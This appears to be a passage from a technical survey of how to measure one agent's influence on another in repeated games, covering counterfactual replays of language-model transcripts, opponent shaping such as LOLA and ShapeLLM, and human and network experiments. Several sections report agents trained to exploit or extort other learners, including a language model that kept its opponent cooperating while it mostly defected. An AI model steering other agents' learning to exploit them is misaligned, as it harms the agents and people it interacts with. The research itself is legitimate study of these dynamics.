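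Their measure is the mutual information, in the current situation, between a source action drawn uniformly at random and the target's next state, such as its position. They argue that a robot close to another and in its path can affect it whichever way the first robot moves, while a distant robot has much less influence. The measure therefore shows how much the source could affect the target at that moment, without isolating the effect of the action the source actually took.

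Du and colleagues prove that any way of drawing replacement actions will reveal whether there is an effect, as long as every action has some chance of being drawn. The size of the measured effect still depends on how likely each action is to be drawn.

In simulations of pursuit, navigation and lining up between two points, agents rewarded for this kind of influence earned more than agents given the reward of Jaques and colleagues. The former earned significantly less when the replacement actions came from stored past play instead of uniform draws. Du and colleagues conclude that uniform draws measure influence more accurately. But the experiment compared only how much the agents earned, and an influence reward can improve learning without measuring influence accurately.

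### Tracing an effect through the target's response

Changing the source's move can affect the result of a match directly and through the target's response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to isolate the part of the effect that passes through a chosen agent.

Take a source that always cooperates, playing ten rounds against tit-for-tat. If the researcher changes its move in round 5 to a defection, the source gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next, when the target retaliates. Its total score falls from 30 to 29. To find how much of this change came through the target, the researcher compares three scenarios:

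1. The source defects in round 5, and both players continue as they normally would. The researcher records the target's later moves.
2. The source cooperates in round 5, as it actually did. The researcher records the source's later moves.
3. The source cooperates in round 5, but the target makes its later moves from scenario 1 and the source makes its later moves from scenario 2.

The source scores 27 in scenario 3 and 30 in scenario 2, so the effect through the target is −3. Someone who saw only the total effect of −1 might conclude that the target's response hardly mattered.

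Triantafyllou and colleagues applied this to simulated sepsis treatment, in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. They took cases in which the patient died and looked for alternative actions that would probably have prevented the death. The AI's alternatives had less effect through the clinician as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and none when the clinician always followed the AI. An older measure, the path-specific effect, was still positive in that case. Even when trust was fairly high, close to 40% of the AI's alternative recommendations worked largely by changing what the clinician did.

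These results concern what would have happened to a particular patient, which is harder to establish than an average. For example, the target above cooperates with probability 0.9 after the source cooperates and 0.3 after it defects. If both cooperated in a match, we can only say that the probability that the target would still have cooperated had the source defected is between 0.22 and 0.33. More matches wouldn't narrow this range, because no match shows what the target would have done after the move the source didn't make.

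Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer, 0.33 here, by assuming that chance pushes the target in the same direction after either move. In a test with known answers, assuming the wrong direction for some actions could cause large errors, although the sepsis results changed little under five other assumptions. The average difference of +0.6 needs no such assumption. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) draws the same distinction for language models and requires individual answers to average to the population effect.

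### Looking several steps ahead

Comparing only the target's next move can miss later effects. The counter from the first section defects until the source has cooperated four times, so if the source cooperates in every round, the counter starts cooperating in round 5. Suppose the researcher changes the source's round 3 move to a defection. The counter defects in round 4 with or without the change, so the one-step effect is zero, but it now defects in round 5 as well.

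*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens over several steps. It replaces one of the source agent's actions, keeps the other agents' current actions the same, and then lets everyone act normally in a learned simulation of the game. It measures the distance between the teammates' states after the original action and after the replacement, averaged over the replacements and the steps.

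This average is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the influence was helpful or harmful. Yu and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for influence when the team seems to be doing worse than expected. This reduction depends on how the whole team does at that step, so an agent can still get credit for a harmful action if its teammates did well.

The method earned more than Du and colleagues' method in all three simulated movement tasks, and won 86.0% of battles in the video game StarCraft, compared with 78.1% for theirs. In a pursuit task, a version that looked only one step ahead earned 27.4% less than the full method, and a version without the adjustment for team performance earned 17.9% less.

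Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. The table gives averages over three StarCraft maps. The separation score measures how well the simulation distinguishes actions with large effects from actions with small ones; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Steps ahead | Separation score | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
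| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

By ten steps, accumulated errors in the learned simulation had hidden the effects. A repeated matrix game has simple, known rules, so a researcher who can run the target agent itself avoids these errors. Chance still makes the two copies diverge, but more repetitions can average out that variation.

*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) uses "influence" differently, to mean how much an agent helps its teammates improve, whether or not their next actions change.

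### Editing a language model's transcript

A language model with fixed weights and no outside memory knows about the match only through its prompt, so copying the prompt copies its state. The test has four steps:

1. Save the transcript of a match up to the end of a chosen round.
2. Make a second copy with a different source move in that round, and change the payoffs and running totals to match.
3. Ask the target for its next move many times from each copy, and compare the cooperation rates.
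4. To measure later effects, let both copies continue to the end of the match.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, but changed the wording of messages instead of a move. Language models played Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day, rewrote everything one player said that day in simpler, richer or more polite language, and replayed the day. They checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning, and ran 4,335 replays.

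Li and colleagues also replayed the same days without rewriting anything, and 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. A researcher who compared edited replays only with the original would have attributed those changes to the edits. Simpler language changed votes 4.2 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, and richer language 3.9 points more often, but neither difference was significant after correction for 15 tests. The researchers conclude that wording did not change how much the other players trusted the speaker.

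The main measure, the share of votes that changed, doesn't measure whether the changes helped or hurt the speaker. In a separate analysis, players received 0.09 more votes against them per day with simpler language than with the neutral paraphrase, but this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.064).

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that replays runs of a single language-model agent and can either force a different action at one step or let the model choose again. The model also chooses all later steps again, so Shah explains that an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because a crucial later decision came out differently. In a repeated game, researchers can avoid this error by comparing edited copies with unedited copies that continue from the same round.

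Changing one move at a time can also mislead when moves act together. Suppose a target defects only after two defections in a row, and the source defects in rounds 4 and 5. Changing either move to cooperation makes the target cooperate in round 6, so each defection appears fully responsible. If the source had cooperated in both rounds, changing one move to defection would have had no effect. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over all the orders in which the researcher could change the steps. In this example, each defection gets half. In a test where two steps were known to cause the outcome together, the tool gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave the irrelevant step about zero.

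Some training methods for teams of language models use the same idea. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one called C3, which fixes the history before a decision, samples alternative messages or actions for one agent, and compares the team's final results. This measures how the agent's choice affects the team's success, which can change even if no other agent behaves differently.

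### How many continuations are needed

If a model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word) and the provider reveals the token probabilities, researchers can read the exact probability that it cooperates on the next move without repeating the run. If the provider doesn't reveal them, repetition is needed. It is also needed if the model reasons before answering, because the answer then depends on which reasoning it happens to produce.

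With n continuations from each copy, the standard error of the difference is

√( [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / n )

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, 100 continuations of each copy estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.055, so a 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate. A hundred is more than enough to detect this difference of 0.6, but reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between probabilities near one half takes about 390 continuations of each copy. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests how much a single sentence matters in a model's reasoning by comparing 100 continuations that include the sentence with 100 that don't.

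But continuations of one history only show how the target responds after that history, so it is better to spread them across many histories, as with prompt wordings. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across histories, splitting 200 continuations of each kind among 20 histories instead of two reduces the standard error of the average effect from as much as 0.22 to at most 0.08. The histories should come from separate matches, because two rounds of the same match share most of their history.

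*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software-writing agents by testing alternative actions. It provides some evidence that extra samples at the same step help less than they would if sampling were the only source of noise. Doubling the samples improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21% instead of 41%.

With ordinary programs, the researcher can also give both copies the same random numbers. If a target cooperates with probability 0.55 in one copy and 0.45 in the other, its moves then differ only 10% of the time, and the researcher needs less than a fifth as many runs for the same precision. Sharing random numbers is difficult with language models because the texts soon diverge. According to Shah, models on shared servers may not give exactly the same output twice even at temperature zero, although a local model with a fixed seed did.

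### Histories the agents would never produce

An edited transcript can contain a combination of moves that would never occur. If the source defected in round 5 and the target retaliated in round 6, changing only the source's move makes the retaliation look unprovoked. The target's move in round 7 may then be a response to its own apparent aggression. The researcher can avoid this by discarding everything after the edited move and letting the match continue from there.

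The edited move may also be out of character. If a source has cooperated 30 times and then defects, the target may suspect a mistake, and its response may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary defections. The test is still valid, because the target's response to that history is real. A learned model of the target is less reliable here, since its training data may contain no such defections.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in the reasoning of single models. Sentences that the researchers inserted had small and unstable effects on the models' decisions compared with sentences the models produced themselves when sampled again. Changing a source's move is less of a problem than inserting a thought, because the target didn't write the move. But the same concern applies to editing the target's reasoning or messages, if the transcript includes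 them.

If the source is also a language model, the researcher can sample its move repeatedly from the same history and keep some samples in which it cooperated and some in which it defected. Every history is then one that the agents could have produced. But if the source also sends messages, those sent with a defection may differ from those sent with cooperation, and the target could be responding to the messages rather than the move. Sampling is also slow for rare moves, since a source that defects once in 1,000 times needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one defection.

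### One-step and lasting effects

The same change in the target's next move can have very different consequences later. In the table, both players cooperate until round 5 of a ten-round match, when the researcher changes the source's move to a defection.

| Target | What the source does afterwards | Target's moves in rounds 6–10 | Cooperative moves lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | DCCCC | 1 |
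| Tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat | DCDCD | 3 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperates | DDDDD | 5 |

The one-step effect is the same in all three rows, because the target would certainly have cooperated in round 6 and now certainly defects. The first two rows have the same target, so the two further losses come from the source retaliating against the target's retaliation. The edited move still causes these losses, but they depend on how the source plays for the rest of the match. To measure the target's response on its own, the researcher can make the source repeat its original later moves in both copies.

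Replacing all of the source's moves instead of one is the same test as comparing two strategies, described in the first section. *MACIE* (2025) does this by replacing one agent's whole sequence of actions and using a learned model to simulate how the others respond. The effect of the whole sequence may differ from the sum of the effects of its moves. For example, if the target defects only after two defections in a row, neither defection has an effect alone, but the two together do.

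A language model can respond directly to an edited move only while that move is in its prompt. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), language models played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs, but saw only the last ten rounds each time. A change to the program's move in round 5 would be visible when the model chose its moves in rounds 6 to 15. Any effect after that would have to come through later moves that the change had affected. Against a program that always cooperates, those could only be the model's own moves. An agent that updates its network during the match could still be affected by the edited move after that move was no longer in its input.

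## Influence on how another agent learns

An agent that learns between matches can carry a partner's influence into later matches, including matches with other partners. The agent updates its strategy using data that includes the partner's moves, so those moves can affect its play long after they have dropped out of its memory, even if its play showed no change during the match in which they were made.

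*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest agent of this kind, the naive learner. After each match, it moves its strategy a small step in the direction that would have raised its payoff, treating the partner's strategy as fixed.

Suppose a target cooperates with probability p in every round, whatever has happened so far, and p starts at 0.5. After each match, the target calculates the slope of its average payoff with respect to p and adds 0.1 times that slope to p. The table uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ignores the opening round.

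| Source | Target's payoff | New p | Source's payoff at p = 0.5 | Source's payoff at the new p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 − 2p | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Always defects | 1 − p | 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 + 3p − p² | 0.7 | 2.25 | 2.61 |

In the first match, the target cooperates half the time against all three sources. Its response gap is zero, and changing one of the source's moves would not change any later move in that match. In the second match, the target cooperates 70% of the time if it learned from tit-for-tat and 30% if it learned from a constant cooperator. Tit-for-tat's influence relative to constant cooperation is therefore 0.4, all of which appears in the second match. The target learns to defect when playing a constant cooperator because that source never punishes defection.

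### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means acting so as to steer how another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and their method is known as LOLA. An ordinary learner maximises V(θ₁, θ₂), its expected payoff given its own strategy θ₁ and the target's strategy θ₂. A LOLA learner maximises

V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive target would take next. In the table, a source that looks only at the current match prefers to defect, which earns 3.00. If it judges each strategy by its payoff after the target's update, tit-for-tat is slightly better (2.61 against 2.60). LOLA doesn't choose from a list like this. It adjusts the source's strategy gradually, in whatever direction raises the second kind of payoff.

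*COLA* (2022) credits LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also points out that LOLA assumes its target is a naive learner, so its predictions are wrong for any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent.

Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) in 2022. The method uses no explicit model of the target. It treats a long series of matches as one task and learns by trial and error which strategies earn the source the highest total payoff while the target keeps learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts surprising episodes in AI research, reports that the researchers had not expected this kind of learning to produce such complex strategies.

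Many shaping methods need information that a source wouldn't have if the target were a person. According to Lee and colleagues, LOLA needs the target's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and M-FOS uses both players' strategies in simple games. Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule that, after training, uses only the source's own payoffs and its record of play. They rewarded the rule for its payoffs over 100 matches, mostly against naive learners and copies of itself, and never for shaping. It still came first on average in a tournament against established shaping methods, and they describe its behaviour as consistent with opponent shaping.

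### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted model-free shaping to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters. They answered with a single letter, and the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on their payoffs. Training ran in trials of five 20-round matches, which the paper calls episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two kinds of player differed in several ways:

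| | Ordinary learner | Shaper |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its weights | After each match | After five matches |
| Learns to maximise | Its payoff in one match | Its payoff over five matches |
| Sees in its prompt | The last round | The last round, and how often each outcome has occurred in the trial |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ |

After training, the two agents in each pair played 100 matches against each other. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, or ten for some pairs of ordinary learners. The table gives average payoffs per round.

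| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player who defected on a cooperator received 4 rather than 5. In chicken, a player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both lose heavily if neither swerves.

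In the stag hunt, players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare gives a player 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and the target's payoffs stayed the same. All of these pairs ended up cooperating.

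Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that language models can shape one another's learning through interaction alone, either to exploit the other player or to reach a better outcome for both.

### What the payoffs show

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' average payoffs determine how often each cooperated, though scores usually reveal little about moves. This is because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does. The shaper averaged 3.96 and the target 0.10, so the target cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3%. The ordinary learners averaged 1.00 each, which means they defected throughout.

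Targets in different trained pairs may behave differently because they learned different strategies or because they are reacting to different partner behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, both targets faced a partner that almost always defected, yet one cooperated nearly every time and the other never did, so their strategies must have differed in at least that situation. The stag hunt provides weaker evidence because the shaper hunted stag and the ordinary partner usually hunted hare. A target that copied its partner's last move would have produced the same results without learning anything.

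The target's payoff of 0.10 is also lower than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. If the target had learned to secure at least 1, the shaper could have earned at most 3.67. The shaper earned more than that, and the reason isn't obvious.

Once the target cooperated almost all the time, it may have defected too rarely to learn that defection would increase its reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues met a similar problem when they reversed the order of the moves in the prompt. Both players then started out cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the researchers added a training bonus for varied moves. One could test this explanation by freezing the shaper, continuing the target's training and making the target defect occasionally. If it soon learned to defect, its cooperation had depended on a lack of exploration.

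### Which difference mattered

The shaper may have changed the target's strategy, but it differed from an ordinary learner in at least four ways. The researchers tested one of these differences by giving an ordinary learner counts of past outcomes. That learner and its opponent still earned 1.00 each in the prisoner's dilemma.

In chicken, the learner with the counts earned 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, the learner earned 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. They attribute the first result, which looked like shaping, to a favourable start, because changing the letters changed how often the opponent swerved before any training.

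The paper concludes that extra information alone is not enough for shaping. But the learner's counts restarted from zero in each match, while the shaper's continued through all five, so the learner never had a record that could show how its opponent was changing from match to match.

This control also left out the difference in learning speed. The shaper updated a fifth as often as the target and at a tenth of the target's learning rate, so the target was learning against a partner that hardly changed. A more complete control would give an ordinary learner the shaper's counts, learning rate and update schedule, but train it to maximise its payoff in each match separately. If the target learned to defect against this learner, the shaper's longer horizon would be the likely reason the target behaved differently against the shaper.

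Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the target's starting behaviour by using different letters for its moves. They wanted targets that initially cooperated 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, but the three they selected averaged about 75%, 66% and 33% over the possible prompts. The shapers earned 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98, and the targets earned 0.07 or less. They trained a new shaper for each target and adjusted its training settings, so these tests show that the training method works against several targets, but not that a single trained shaper would work against them all.

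The starting targets were also more alike than those averages suggest. Exploitation depends mostly on how a target responds after it cooperated and the other player defected. If the first letter in the reported outcomes is the target's own move, as in the prompts, the three targets then cooperated with probabilities of 0.89, 0.87 and 0.75. Before any training, they would have cooperated in about 86%, 86% and 49% of rounds against a constant defector. The shaper may therefore have influenced the target largely by keeping it from learning to defect the way ordinary learners did, rather than by teaching it to cooperate from scratch.

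### Testing frozen copies

A more direct check of whether a strategy has changed is to test the target away from the source:

1. Save a copy of the target before training.
2. Train some copies with the source and others with an alternative source, for the same number of matches.
3. Save the trained copies, and switch off learning and deliberate exploration in all of them.
4. Have the untrained and trained copies play the same standard opponents, using the same instructions.
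5. Compare their cooperation rates.

Comparing a trained copy of the target with the untrained one shows how its strategy changed. Comparing the two groups of trained copies measures the source's influence relative to the alternative. If the source prevents a change, the target will look much as it did before training, so the first comparison alone could miss the source's influence.

The standard opponents should include some that defect. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, for example, the shaper's opponent could have learned either to always cooperate or to play tit-for-tat. Both strategies would have earned about 3 against a cooperative shaper, and only the opponent's response to a defection would show which one it had learned.

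A researcher with access to the model can test the ordinary learners in ShapeLLM without running any matches. These learners saw only the rules and the last round, so they had five possible prompts, one for the opening and one for each outcome. They answered with a single letter, so the researcher can read the model's probability of cooperating after each prompt. Garcia Segura and colleagues did this for the three starting targets. Repeating this after training would show which responses had changed.

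The researcher has to turn off the target's learning during the test, or the target would start to learn from the standard opponents. To find out how long the change lasts, the researcher can switch learning back on in another copy of the target, train it with a new partner, and count the matches until it plays like targets that never met the source.

The unit of analysis is the trained target, no matter how many test matches each copy plays. With five training runs for each source, the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008. The test gives this value only if every target in one group cooperates more than every target in the other.

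### Learning without new weights

Some agents adapt during a match even if their weights never change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read the whole record of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma before each move. They first trained an agent against memory-one players with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent didn't know which player it was facing, but it learned to work this out from the moves and settle on the most profitable reply within the match.

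They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which was exploitable because it adapted to its partner. The new agent drew it into unequal cooperation and took the larger share of the payoffs.

When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative, first within matches and then, as their weights changed, from one match to the next. Agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their matches against another learner and half against random memory-one players. They ended up defecting against each other if they played only against another learner, or if the researchers told them whom they were facing. These results held on average over ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues conclude that training against varied partners makes agents adapt within a match, which makes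 them open to extortion, and that mutual extortion then leads to cooperation.

A frozen-copy test that begins with an empty record would find no influence on the frozen agent, because its weights are the same before and after it meets the extortioner. To detect the influence, the researcher has to keep the record. For example, one copy could play 50 rounds with the extortioner while a second copy plays 50 with a different partner. Both copies would then play the remaining 50 rounds against the same standard opponent. If they behave differently in those rounds, their earlier partners are still influencing them. Clearing the record removes this influence, but it would not remove influence from training that had changed the weights.

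The agents in this study were small networks trained only on the game. Large language models also adapt to what is in their prompt, but how easily such extortion would work against them is an open question.

### Attempts to teach among people

Researchers can look for a person's attempts to influence a partner's learning in that person's own decisions, whether or not the attempts succeed. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) had 64 students play two games for 20 rounds each, with one partner per game. Each player had three actions, and each game had a single equilibrium in which neither player chose at random. In every round, the students also estimated the probability of each of their partner's actions, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

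A student who cares only about the current round will choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given what he or she believes the partner will do. Hyndman and colleagues use "teacher" for a student who gives up some of that payoff by repeatedly choosing the equilibrium action to change what the partner expects.

Students often seemed to teach the other player in this way. When they departed from the best reply to their beliefs in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 61.8% of the time in one game and 46.3% in the other, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. Both figures were lower in the last ten rounds, when there was less time left to benefit from teaching. Careless statements of belief could produce some departures from the best reply, but they don't easily explain why students chose the equilibrium action in so many of them.

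One successful teacher chose the equilibrium action for five rounds, although another action would have been more profitable given his beliefs. He gave up in round 6, the same round in which his partner first tried her part of the equilibrium. He then resumed, and the pair played the equilibrium from round 9 to the end.

In another pair, the teacher persisted with the equilibrium action for ten rounds, although it was the best reply to her beliefs in only two of them. Her partner tried his own equilibrium action three times but never came to expect hers strongly enough to stay with it. She mostly gave up after round 10. Her partner would have earned 37% more if he had kept to the equilibrium action from round 4.

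Of the 64 pairs (32 in each game), 33 settled on the equilibrium. Among the other 31 pairs, Hyndman and colleagues found 22 runs of three or more rounds in which a player kept choosing the equilibrium action. In 16 of these runs, the action was not the best reply when the run began, so they count as failed attempts to teach. Looking only at pairs that reached the equilibrium would have missed these failed attempts.

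Hyndman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to partners who were slow to update their beliefs. The 22 unsuccessful runs lasted 5.64 rounds on average, while in successful pairs the second player usually followed the first after about three. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out unsuccessful runs of one or two rounds but includes successful pairs in which the partner followed that quickly. The players' beliefs provide better evidence. Players in unsuccessful pairs chose the best reply to their beliefs at least as often as those in successful pairs, so the failures seem to have come from what players expected, not from an inability to respond to it.

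A partner might reach the equilibrium without being taught, so reaching it doesn't prove that teaching worked. When the researchers made teaching harder, by changing partners every round or hiding the partner's payoffs, fewer players settled on the equilibrium. This suggests that teaching helps, but the changes may also have made the game harder to learn. A cleaner test would pair some students with a programmed partner that teaches and others with one that always plays the best reply to its own forecast.

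### Steering programmed learners

If the agent being influenced is a program, the researcher knows how it learns and can work out what it would have done against a different opponent. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people each played 40 rounds against one of five learning programs. Each player chose how much of a product to make, and the price fell as the total rose. In equilibrium, both players make 36 units and earn 1,296 per round. The people knew they were playing a computer but not which rule it followed.

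The researchers classed a person as a leader if they made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program | How it chooses its next quantity | Leaders, first attempt | Leaders, repeat attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 19% | 32% |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past quantities | 13% | 11% |
| Imitation | Copies whichever player earned more | 15% | 11% |
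| Reinforcement learning | Favours quantities that earned more in the past | 15% | 14% |
| Trial and error | Keeps raising or lowering its quantity until its profit falls | 14% | 25% |

A person who raises output from 36 to 54 earns 324 less in the first round, because the best-response program still makes 36 units. The program then cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 1,458 per round, 162 more than in equilibrium. The person recovers the first-round loss after two more rounds.

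This program reacts only to the last round, so it returns to its old behaviour as soon as the person does. Fictitious play learns and forgets more slowly. If a person makes 36 units a round for 20 rounds and 54 a round for the next 20, fictitious play has cut its own output only to about 31 or 32 by the end.

The same attempt fails against a program that learns by imitation. When a person makes 54 units and the program 36, the person earns more, so the program copies the 54 and both earn nothing. The person has influenced the program, but not in the intended direction, so whether an attempt succeeded has to be measured separately from whether it had any influence.

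One person found a more elaborate way to manipulate the best-response program, by repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42. Producing 108 units drove the price to zero and lost money, but it made the program produce almost nothing in the next round. The cycle has an expected profit of 1,520 per round, which is more than steady leadership earns and only 2 less than the best possible cycle. When asked to explain his decisions, he wrote "tried to trick him" after one match and "tricked him" after another.

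High profits alone don't show that a player tried to steer the program or succeeded in doing so. The highest earner in the experiment averaged 2,117 per round against the reinforcement learner, which had settled on about 10 units. Dürsch and colleagues attribute this to luck, and the player described their own approach as a rule of thumb.

A better benchmark was a simulated player that was always given the program's next quantity and made the most profitable reply to it, ignoring later rounds. People who played more than once earned more on average than this simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement-learning and trial-and-error programs. Nobody can beat a perfect reply within a single round, so the extra profit must have come from how the program behaved in later rounds. However, most of these people had chosen to play again on the internet, so they may have been unusually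 keen or skilled.

People may be less likely to try to influence an opponent's learning when the opponent is human. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, people playing other people made about 9% less than the equilibrium quantity, whereas those playing the programs made 33% more. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care more about fairness towards a human opponent, expect retaliation or think that a human is harder to fool. Part of the gap arises because online participants were not paid, but even paid participants in the laboratory made 17% more than the equilibrium quantity against the programs.

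## Influence in groups of more than two

In a two-player game, one player can influence the other only directly. With a third, player A can also influence player C by changing what player B does, even if C never sees A's moves. C may be responding to both A and B, so a change in C's behaviour that follows A's move may be due to B. Players with the same prompt or a similar background may also start cooperating at the same time without influencing one another.

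When player A affects player C through player B, researchers call the effect indirect influence. It is usually much weaker than direct influence. Suppose B is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate if A has just cooperated, and C responds to B in the same way. A's effect on C is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points. If a fourth player responds to C in the same way, A's effect on that player is less than 3 points.

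### The reflection problem

A group's average behaviour includes its members' own behaviour, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the group influenced its members. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. He compared it to watching a person and their reflection in a mirror move together and trying to work out which causes the other to move.

Suppose three groups each contain players A, B and C. Each player cooperates 20% of the time in the first group, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. The groups have different prompts, and each prompt alone would produce the rate observed in its group. The table gives three explanations that fit these rates equally well. The last two columns show what would happen in the 40% group if a program that always cooperates replaced one player.

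| Explanation | How the players behave | Others' rate if the program replaces A | Others' rate if the program replaces B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | Everyone follows the prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mutual influence | Each player's rate is halfway between the prompt's rate and the average of the other two | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A leads | A follows the prompt, and B and C are halfway between the prompt's rate and A's | 0.7 | 0.4 |

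Regressing each player's rate on a group average that includes that player's own rate always gives a slope of 1, so the slope is no evidence of influence. Using the other players' moves from the previous round doesn't isolate influence either, because the shared prompt affects both those moves and the player's next one. Replacing A in some groups and B in others would distinguish all three explanations.

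### Tracing contributions through changing groups

One way to separate influence from similarity is to regroup players repeatedly at random. Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, used data from an earlier experiment in which 240 people played public goods games in groups of four. Each person had 20 units per round, and every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each group member. The game lasted six rounds, the groups changed after each one, and nobody met the same person twice. In one version, players could also pay to punish one another by reducing their earnings.

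Suppose Fay and Ed are in the same group in round 1, and Ed and Ann are in round 2. Ann never sees what Fay contributed. If Ann contributes more in round 3 when Fay contributed more in round 1, Fay may have influenced her through Ed. The table shows how much more a person contributed for each extra unit contributed by someone one, two or three steps away, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Steps away | Without punishment | With punishment |
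|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.21) |
| 2 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) |
| 3 | Not significant | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |

Fowler and Christakis conclude that cooperation spreads from person to person, up to three steps away. They estimate that when one person contributes an extra unit in round 1, others respond by contributing about three more units in total over the rest of the game. Without punishment, 1.8 of these units come from the three others in that person's group and 1.2 from the nine people two steps away.

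The direct effect is the best supported of these results, because players couldn't choose their partners and had no chance to repay them. The three-step estimate is harder to accept. Fowler and Christakis explain that an indirect effect should be the product of the direct effects at each step. By this rule, the two-step effect without punishment should be 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, which is within the reported interval. But the three-step effect with punishment should be about 0.006, which is a tenth of the estimate and well below the reported interval.

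Some pairs may have had more than one three-step path between them, which would raise the expected effect a little. Differences between sessions could also be part of the explanation. If players in one session tended to be more generous than players in another, contributions would be related at every distance, and random grouping within sessions wouldn't remove this. The controls that Fowler and Christakis list include the round and the player's own earlier contribution, but not the session.

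The estimate of three extra units adds up only the effects with p-values below 0.05, which favours estimates that chance has made larger. The regressions also estimate what people would have contributed if they could have gone below 0 or above 20, so the effect on actual contributions is smaller.

In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) found that cooperation spread from person to person in another set of experiments. The spread lasted longer and reached further when punishment cost the punisher little and the person punished a lot.

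### Placing programs in a fixed network

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, controlled the source's behaviour instead. They arranged 24 players in a network, each with five neighbours who stayed the same for all ten rounds. Players could contribute up to 10 points per round and saw only their neighbours' contributions. The shape of the network did not significantly affect how much players contributed.

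In some networks, programs took four of the 24 places and contributed either everything or nothing in every round. When nearly every person had exactly one program as a neighbour, the programs directly influenced people's contributions, raising them by contributing everything and lowering them by contributing nothing.

To test for indirect influence, Suri and Watts placed four generous programs in two adjacent pairs, so that some people were two steps from the nearest program. These people contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in networks without programs. People with two programs as neighbours contributed more than people with none but less than people with one, so the effects of several sources don't simply add up. Suri and Watts suggest that too many generous neighbours tempt people to free ride.

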